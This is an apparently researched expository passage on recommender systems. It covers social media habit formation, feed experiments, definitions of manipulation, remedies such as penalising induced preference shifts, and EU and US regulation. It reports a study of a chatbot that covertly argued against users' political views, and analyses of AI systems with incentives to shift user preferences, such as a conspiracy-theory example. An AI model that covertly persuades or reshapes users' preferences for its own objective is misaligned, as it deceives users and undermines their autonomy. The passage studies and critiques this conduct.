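*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes a 2020 experiment on about 2,000 American adults and six major platforms. The researchers paid some participants to use social media less for a limited period, and these participants continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is habit-forming. The researchers also let people set limits on their own future screen time, and use fell substantially. People who were content with their use had no reason to set a limit, so this suggests that some were using the apps more than they wanted, and that an app that increases use isn't necessarily giving people something they want.

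Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. A summary by The Hamilton Project (2026), an economic policy group, puts this at 48 minutes a day, which implies total use of about two and a half hours a day. During the experiment, participants who cut down were less likely to report losing sleep over their phones or using them for longer than they intended, and their wellbeing improved modestly.

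The experiment measured the drop in use directly, while the 31% figure also depends on the economic model. The participants paid little attention to how today's use would affect their later habits, so they resemble the short-sighted user in the earlier habit example more than Becker and Murphy's far-sighted one. But the experiment did not change what the apps showed, so it can't show how much of the habit comes from content selection.

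Even a small obstacle can reduce habitual use. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a field experiment with 280 people in which a tool made them wait briefly whenever they opened an app, then let them change their minds. They opened the apps 57% less often over six weeks. In a trial of smartwatch prompts, however, the initial drop in screen time shrank over two weeks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how much people valued Facebook in its group without adverts and in a group with them. They asked users whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a sum between $5 and $100, and carried out a random 2% of the choices. The typical user wanted $31.95 in the group without adverts and $31.04 in the group with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People without adverts spent more time on Facebook but did not value it detectably more. Five of the seven researchers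 worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research. The price a person demands also doesn't separate enjoyment from habit, since someone who regrets her habit may still want a lot of money to go without.

### Feeds and attitudes

A feed's effect on people's opinions is harder to measure than its effect on how much they use the platform. During the 2020 American election campaign, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users feeds in roughly chronological order for three months. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The experiment detected no change in political polarisation.

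That does not prove that ranking has no effect on attitudes, because a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it also increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70%, so different effects may have cancelled out. But the result is typical. Cunningham and colleagues brought together experts from seven platforms and several research institutions. The experts agreed that ranking changes can affect how often people report experiences such as harassment, but seldom affect satisfaction, wellbeing or polarisation enough for an ordinary test to detect.

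Narrower changes have had clearer results. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Moving posts that expressed partisan hostility down the feed made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made people feel about two points colder.

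Germain Gauthier and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) assigned about 5,000 X users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some questions, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. If so, part of the lasting user state was the list of accounts each user followed, which would persist even if the user's new opinions would not have lasted on their own.

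Naijia Liu and colleagues ran experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube (*PNAS*, 2025). Slanted recommendations influenced which videos people chose but had little effect on their views about policy.

In these experiments, researchers chose the slant of the feed. In the model of Rossi and colleagues, the reader's clicks determine the slant, and each shift in her opinion changes her next clicks. Testing whether this loop pushes people further and further in one direction would require running it for months and questioning the same people repeatedly.

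### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company could also try to change opinions on purpose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

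Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, covert persuasion would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation by 21 points. The researchers measured the conversation's effect immediately afterwards, so some of it would probably have faded. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

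The covert effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a topic with many openings and later added economic news and suggested questions to create more. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it. Among those who received the argument because of the treatment, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Passages naming basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

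Repetition did not seem to help either. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for persuasion later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Seven weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over time, whereas in the models of drifting opinion the effect of a steady push grows until the user reaches her new resting point. But the average person in the covert group had only two or three such conversations in eight weeks, while a feed selects everything its users see. The experiment is good evidence against covert persuasion through occasional remarks, but much weaker evidence about a system that chooses every item.

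Users in the covert persuasion group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to continue using it, although they sent about as many messages as the others during the experiment. In the satisfaction model, a covert argument would be an item with a negative effect on the user's state, and a company would use it only if it valued the change in opinion more than the lost visits. Velez and colleagues point out that a determined company could go further than they did, for instance by training a model to persuade instead of instructing it to. The chatbot also followed fixed instructions, whereas a planning app would learn which arguments worked on which users.

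### The predicted hold at a threshold

In the model of Calvano and colleagues, the app moves a user in one direction until she reaches a point where her chance of visiting jumps, then keeps her there. None of these experiments observed this pattern. They measured how people respond to content and whether a new system brings them back more often, but they did not track an app's choices for each user alongside her satisfaction. The pattern is a mathematical result, as are the permanent shifts in taste in some preference models. Other researchers have produced preference shifts only with simulated users.

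Pandora's results come closest to showing whether such jumps exist. Listening fell in a straight line as the number of adverts rose, with no level at which many people suddenly left. That counts against a threshold shared by all listeners, but each listener could still have her own. Suppose each listener quits once adverts exceed a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 50 an hour. Each additional advert an hour then drives away 2% of the original audience, so total listening still falls in a straight line.

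The experiment with hidden adverts on Facebook partly tests the prediction that the platform holds a user at a threshold. If Facebook were doing this and the extension made her more satisfied, the best policy would be to send her more adverts until she returned to the threshold. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that Facebook kept sending the same number. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because use rose by just 6% and Facebook may not have detected a change in the user's state.

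They also found that 67% of the daily variation in the share of adverts in people's feeds came from lasting differences between users. A hold would produce a steady, personal level of advertising like this. So would Facebook showing more adverts to the kinds of people who mind them less, which is how the researchers interpret the result. To tell the two apart, an experiment would have to raise or lower the satisfaction of randomly chosen users by enough for the app to detect, then record whether the app's choices returned it to its earlier level.

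## When steering is manipulation and how it can be limited

The app in the earlier three-level example may hold a user's satisfaction steady, pay to raise it or lower it, depending on how hard it is for her to return and how far away the upper threshold is. In all three cases, its only aim is to maximise discounted revenue. Her welfare is not part of the calculation, and nobody at the company has to intend to help or harm her.

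The objective alone therefore doesn't determine whether an app manipulates its users, because that also depends on how one defines manipulation and, even more, on what the user state represents.

### Tests for manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions of manipulation by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Many philosophers add that manipulation bypasses a person's rational judgement.

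A system has an incentive to change a user if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers test for this with a causal influence diagram, which draws an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it affects. The incentive exists if arrows lead from the system's action through the user's state to its reward. In the model of Calvano and colleagues, content changes satisfaction, satisfaction changes the chance of a visit, and visits bring revenue. Every app in the model that gives weight to future revenue therefore has the incentive, including one that cuts its adverts so that people will like it. The incentive is too common to count as manipulation by itself. It also isn't strictly necessary for manipulation, since a chatbot can learn manipulative habits by imitating human writing.

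Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if it can be understood as planning for that effect to achieve an objective. They add that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that its designers remain responsible. They also review a stricter definition by Hal Ashton, which has four conditions: the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. An app that has its users' demand functions and solves the Bellman equation meets all four. The news recommender of Rossi and colleagues does not, because it only counts clicks and has no representation of the reader's opinion. Yet it can turn a mild supporter of a policy into an opponent, so a definition of manipulation that requires intent would exclude a system with a large effect.

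Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Carroll, Chan and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't accept it. A user knows that adverts irritate her, but she probably doesn't know that the app has chosen their number to stop just short of driving her away. It is unclear which of these facts she must be unaware of for the influence to count as covert. Some manipulation, however, happens in the open. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give the example of a guilt trip, which can work on people who see what is being done to them.

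Harm seems the most natural test of manipulation. On one recent definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Applying this test requires knowing what would have happened otherwise and, if the action changed her preferences, deciding whether to judge the outcome by her old or new ones. Bypassed judgement is no easier to define, because a definition broad enough to include it may also cover a novel that plays on the reader's emotions.

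### Satisfaction, compulsion or belief

In the central model, a higher x makes visits more likely. This variable could measure how good the user's experiences have been, how strong her urge to open the app is, or how firmly she holds a belief that keeps her clicking. The moral assessment depends on which of these x measures, but the equations are the same for all three.

If x is satisfaction, the app works through the user's own judgement. She comes back because earlier visits were good, and raising x means serving her better. Keeping her satisfaction just above the level at which she would leave is stingy, but a shop that charges as much as its customers will pay does the same. Running down her satisfaction is bad service, and she can see that. The case is worse if she needs the app for work and keeps visiting however much she dislikes it. Even then, "coercion" is a better word than "manipulation",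 because she is choosing sensibly when only one option is acceptable.

If x is compulsion, a high value means that the user opens the app against her own wishes, so raising x harms her and lowering it frees her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe how a recommender could draw people into a long video series that they finish only because of the hours they have already spent on it. Nobody could tell from records of visits and revenue whether the "addicted" user in the earlier Instagram example was compelled or was loyal and contented. The harm is also easy to miss on any one day. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a user who stays on a platform when she doesn't want to and fails to do the laundry, which is trivial until such losses add up to years.

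If x is belief, the user may come to approve of what the app did to her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, showing him the theories gives a higher total from the third exposure onwards. A system that plans at least three steps ahead and maximises the total will therefore make him a believer.

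The original Bob wants the system never to show him such material, even if he later becomes a believer, while the converted Bob wants it always to do so. No policy is best by both standards, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues call normative ambiguity. They also point out that a different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence look welcome. If the system had introduced Bob to exercise instead, many people would side with the later Bob. The mathematics can therefore show that a policy changes someone, but can't be used on its own to decide whether the policy should.

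### Influence that people want

A rule against all influence would forbid many things people value. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises is useless unless it changes what students believe, and a good news service changes its readers' beliefs too. People can also ask to be influenced, for instance by telling a recommender to get them interested in mathematics.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that preferences hardly exist independently of the things that shape them. People work out what they want by acting, using tools and dealing with others, so any system that structures these activities helps form those wants. Societies also shape preferences deliberately, through moral education and campaigns against smoking. Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern how preferences develop instead of treating them as fixed targets. They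 require, among other conditions, that people endorse the changes on reflection and that the changes rest on sound information.

This is a good argument against keeping people as they are, but it does little to justify letting a company choose how they change. Schools and health campaigns answer to the public for what they promote, and the student chose to study maths. An app that earns money from one set of tastes has a financial interest in which tastes its users develop, and it usually doesn't have their permission to shape them.

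### Predicting and penalising shifts

The most direct remedy is to forecast how a new recommendation policy will change users' preferences and penalise it for the change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposed a way to do this before release. A neural network is trained on records of what users saw and chose. At each step, it estimates a user's current preferences, and an assumed rule for how preferences determine choices is used to predict the next selection. To forecast a new policy's effect, the designer uses the policy to select the next set of items, simulates the user's choice with the model, adds both to the record and repeats.

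The designer then compares the forecast with changes that seem safe. The paper uses two baselines: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences she would develop if she saw random items, called natural preference shifts. The distance from a baseline is the difference between how much she values the chosen items and how much she would value them with the baseline preferences. If she values a video at 0.9 but would value it at 0.2 under the baseline, the video adds 0.7 to the distance.

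The experiment used simulated users, because only in a simulation can researchers see true preferences. A preference was a direction on a circle, and the users began near 130 degrees. In two regions of the circle, people chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. Users tended to adopt preferences that suited the content they expected to see. The researchers trained one policy to plan ahead and another to consider only the next step, each with and without the penalty. The penalised versions maximised the sum of three scores: the value of the items to the user as she now was, to the user as she began, and to the user as she would have been with random items. When the researchers trained and scored the policies with the true dynamics, the results were:

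| Score | Short-sighted, no penalty | Planning, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Planning, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences with random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the planner got the most engagement and drove users into one small region of the circle. By the users' original standards, the content it showed them had slightly negative value. Adding the penalty raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. But the penalised planner was trained to maximise that score, so the increase shows only that the training worked, which doesn't establish that users were better off. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but it was 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

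The penalty worked better when the recommender planned ahead (16.05) than when it considered one step at a time (12.90). De Pasquale and colleagues make a related point about fairness. They prefer to build the limit into the long-run objective, because corrections at a single step may fail as the feedback between users and recommender continues.

A real company would have to rely on the learned model of its users. When the researchers trained the planners inside that model, the true combined scores were 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The model's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17. These ranked the two policies correctly, but the estimate for the policy without the penalty, which shifted preferences most, was more than twice its true score. A company that checked only that policy against a pass mark of 7 would have approved it.

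### The choice of baseline

A penalty also depends on which changes count as safe. In the earlier example from Rossi and colleagues, a reader began at an opinion of 0.3 and would have averaged 0.15 with random news. A recommender that kept her at 0.3 would depart from the natural baseline, and one that let her reach 0.15 would depart from the initial one. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask what having no recommender means, since it could be random items, a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app at all. If people would have become more polarised without the system, the natural baseline treats that polarisation as the safe outcome.

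Carroll, Foote and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2022 paper, later compared eight objectives for systems whose users can change. Each of them has a serious weakness:

| What the system maximises | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's ratings at each moment | It gains by making her easier to please |
| Her final self's rating of everything | It can ignore every objection she had earlier |
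| Ratings by her initial self | It can lock her into views she would have outgrown |
| Ratings by the selves she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her do better than that |
| Her ratings at each moment, with no influence allowed | Doing nothing is often the only option |
| Her rating of the next step only | It can still influence her and is less capable |
| Ratings by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the set |
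| An outcome that all her possible selves prefer to inaction, or at least accept as no worse | Again, often only inaction qualifies |

An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the weakness of the third and fourth objectives. Derek longs to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. Left alone, he never tries and keeps the ambition. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates every step at −10. Using the natural baseline leads to the same result, because without the system Derek would still want to be a poet.

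Only the last objective in the table allows influence without having to judge which self is right. It would let a tutor teach a pupil something that all versions of her would be glad to know. It doesn't help with Bob's case, because his two selves disagree about everything. Carroll, Foote and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best policy exists for such cases. They take some comfort in people managing to help friends and children acceptably without one.

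### Asking users how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that no baseline of this kind can separate good shifts from bad ones. Two people may come to love the same kind of video through the same recommendations, and one may be delighted by the change while the other regrets it. They differ in their meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, likes a film but wishes she didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that kept his taste unchanged would fail him.

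People usually welcome changes that come from learning or experience and resent changes that someone else has engineered. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest asking for consent before showing content that is likely to shift a preference, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. A recommender could also show users the preferences it has inferred and let them correct mistakes, such as a passion for 1970s musicals inferred from one unusual weekend. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on an app next month, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed.

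Wishes of this kind do affect behaviour, as the voluntary screen-time limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues showed. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could shift the wishes too and then satisfy them. Nobody knows how hard that would be. Asking for approval afterwards is especially weak protection, because the converted Bob would give it gladly. The wording of a question can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people are more willing to choose a medical treatment if they hear its survival rate than if they hear its death rate. And a company that earns money from time spent on its app may lose revenue if users answer honestly.

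Stated wishes are not enough, as these objections show, but they are still necessary because only the user can say whether she wants the preference shift that a forecast predicts. It would help to ask her before the shift as well as after it, and to compare her answers with those of similar users whom the app has randomly assigned to a less personalised feed.

### Short-sighted training

Another proposal is to stop recommenders from planning ahead. A system that optimises only for the next click has no incentive to change the user for later gain. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove that longer horizons can create this incentive. Suppose a system can permanently switch a user from one set of preferences to another, and can then earn a higher average reward than it could ever have earned without the switch. Every optimal policy then makes the switch if the horizon is long enough, because the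 accumulating gain eventually outweighs the one-time loss. For example, if a switch loses 100 units of reward and gains 1 at every later step, the system recovers the loss after 100 steps. For an app that discounts future reward and has no final date, the switch is worthwhile whenever the discount factor exceeds about 0.99.

A short horizon rules out plans that take many steps and removes the incentive for slow ones, but it also leaves out harms that come late. Clickbait gets a click now and erodes trust later, so only a system that ignores later effects would favour it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Short-sighted systems also change people by accident. In the 2022 simulation, the short-sighted policy without a penalty moved users in the same direction as the planner, though less far, and the news recommender of Rossi and colleagues changes users without planning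 at all.

The central model provides another objection to making the app short-sighted. A greedy app shows the three-level user one annoying item and loses her, while a planner without friction keeps her content enough to come back. Short-sightedness offers some protection when the state is a belief, but when the state is satisfaction, it removes the app's only reason to treat her well.

It is also hard to know whether a system is short-sighted. The Pinterest system of Wang and colleagues, for example, looks ahead using ordinary prediction models. Even when a model predicts only the next click, its engineers' choices can give it a longer horizon, because they retrain it, adjust its settings and keep the versions that increase profits over months. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that this process can select for long-term strategies that nobody designed.

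### Leaving the user's state out as a means

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to let a system plan ahead without giving it an incentive to use the person as a means to its objective. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate influence could easily do harm. For example, the system may take a person's political beliefs into account and respond when they change, but its objective doesn't reward changing them.

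To train such a system, the designer estimates how the delicate state would develop under some default behaviour, such as random recommendations. The system then evaluates each possible action as if the delicate state would develop in that way whatever it did. In symbols, it maximises

E[ U(a, Z(ā)) ],

where U is total reward, a the action under consideration, ā the default action, and Z(ā) the path that the delicate state would take under the default.

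In an invented example, a balanced article has a 60% chance of a click today and doesn't change the reader's views, so tomorrow's article also has a 60% chance. A partisan article has a 50% chance today but shifts her views enough to raise tomorrow's chance to 80%. Over two days, the partisan article brings 1.3 expected clicks and the balanced one 1.2, so an ordinary planner chooses the partisan one. If the planner instead calculates tomorrow's chance as if her views had stayed at the default, it expects 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 clicks from the partisan article and chooses the balanced one.

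Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more loyal, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but let the system pursue loyalty, reasoning that a service may fairly earn it by being good. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time.

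But the drift continued. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics. The method removes the system's incentive to change the user's delicate state but does not prevent the change. It is safe only if that state is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions with no incentive to change it are unlikely to do damage. If the content that interests a user most also radicalises her, the system will still show it because it interests her. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove stability. Experiments also usually cannot identify the effects that the method needs beyond a single step, so designers have to rely on a simulator or further assumptions.

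Someone also has to decide what is delicate, and the decision can backfire. If an engineer marked x as delicate in the central model, the app would not be rewarded for future visits that its content brings about. It would then show the highest-revenue item at every visit, just like the greedy app. That is good if x measures compulsion, because her compulsion falls, but bad if x measures satisfaction. To apply the method sensibly, an app that observes only one number for both would first have to find separate measures, perhaps by asking users which visits they regret.

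### Making it easier to leave or harder to return

A regulator could leave the app's objective alone and change the user's options. The central model suggests that a real chance to leave matters a great deal. Suppose that the three-level user, once dissatisfied, doesn't stop visiting but still comes on a fraction p of days, because cancelling is difficult or her friends are all on the app. Without friction, running her down then earns

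4.60 × (1 + 9p) cents,

against 6.40 for holding her at 0. Running her down wins as soon as p exceeds about 4%. At p = 20% it earns 12.9 cents, twice as much as treating her decently. A cap on the most lucrative content would have to halve its revenue, to below 2.3 cents, before the app went back to holding her. If she can leave completely, no cap is necessary.

Making it harder to return is a less predictable remedy. Limits on notifications, for example, add friction, which can lead an app to keep engaged users more satisfied or to give up on less engaged ones. If the state is compulsion, the same incentive could lead the app to make its engaged users more compulsive, so that they never take a day off. The earlier experiment with a waiting screen shows that obstacles can work while the content stays the same, but it doesn't show how an app would respond if every user had a waiting screen.

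Users can also protect themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite survey evidence that people already consider how the recommender will respond when they choose what to consume. This takes effort and some understanding of what the app is doing, so it can't replace limits on the app.

### European law

The EU's AI Act bans "purposefully manipulative" techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman interpret "purposefully" through incentives, intent and covertness, which would separate planned manipulation from accidental manipulation. That reading covers an app that calculates how best to steer its users, but would probably miss one that just shows them more of what they click on. *Manipulation and the AI Act* describes a wider approach, in which a court could infer intent from the aims of the designers or the product, or rely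 on the system's foreseeable effects, as in negligence law. The requirement of significant harm remains an obstacle when each loss is small, such as a load of laundry left undone.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, doesn't depend on intent in this way. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks that their design creates, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against them. On February 6, 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the law. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's concern that the endless supply of new videos could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings false and promised to fight them. The Commission issued further preliminary findings, on the protection of minors,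 in July.

On November 6, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding about the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed shows her, which the Commission considers dangerous when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social network, and that one official said the case addressed "a business model". The investigators found that TikTok had noticed some of the problems in its own risk assessments but had not analysed them properly or taken adequate precautions.

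The alleged mechanism closely resembles the feedback loop that Rossi and colleagues describe, and it requires no planning. A duty to manage risks can therefore cover systems that a ban on purposeful manipulation would miss, but it leaves much room for dispute over what counts as an adequate assessment or a reasonable precaution. Outsiders struggle to take part in that dispute because companies rarely give researchers the access they need to measure a recommender's effects.

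The November findings are preliminary, and TikTok can examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out that the legal reasoning could also apply to other large platforms with similar feeds.

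In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) calls for binding design rules for the whole industry instead of quick fixes. She cites Amnesty International research in which TikTok's feed drew children who watched mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. General rules would give companies more certainty and wouldn't require a separate investigation of each company. But a rule against one feature, such as endless scrolling, doesn't change the app's objective, and the app can still optimise for it using its remaining features.

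### American state laws

Two American states regulate the feed itself. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, both from 2024, define an addictive feed broadly as one that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or her device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts she has chosen to follow. Companies need a parent's consent to show such a feed to a minor or to send her certain notifications overnight. New York's act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. California's act, as passed, first covers users whom a company knows to be minors. From January 2027, it also requires companies to take reasonable steps to establish which users are adults.

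These definitions don't depend on manipulation, so no one has to prove intent, a shift in preferences or harm to a particular child. In the models' terms, the laws stop the ranking from depending on the user's state, which breaks the feedback loop between clicks and content. But they also block personalisation that a teenager would endorse, unless a parent agrees.

They do much less about satisfaction. An app holds the three-level user at 0 by showing her the same kind of item at every visit, so it needs no information about her beyond the demand function she shares with similar users. An app with a purely chronological feed could still set the number of adverts for all its young users just below the level at which many of them would leave.
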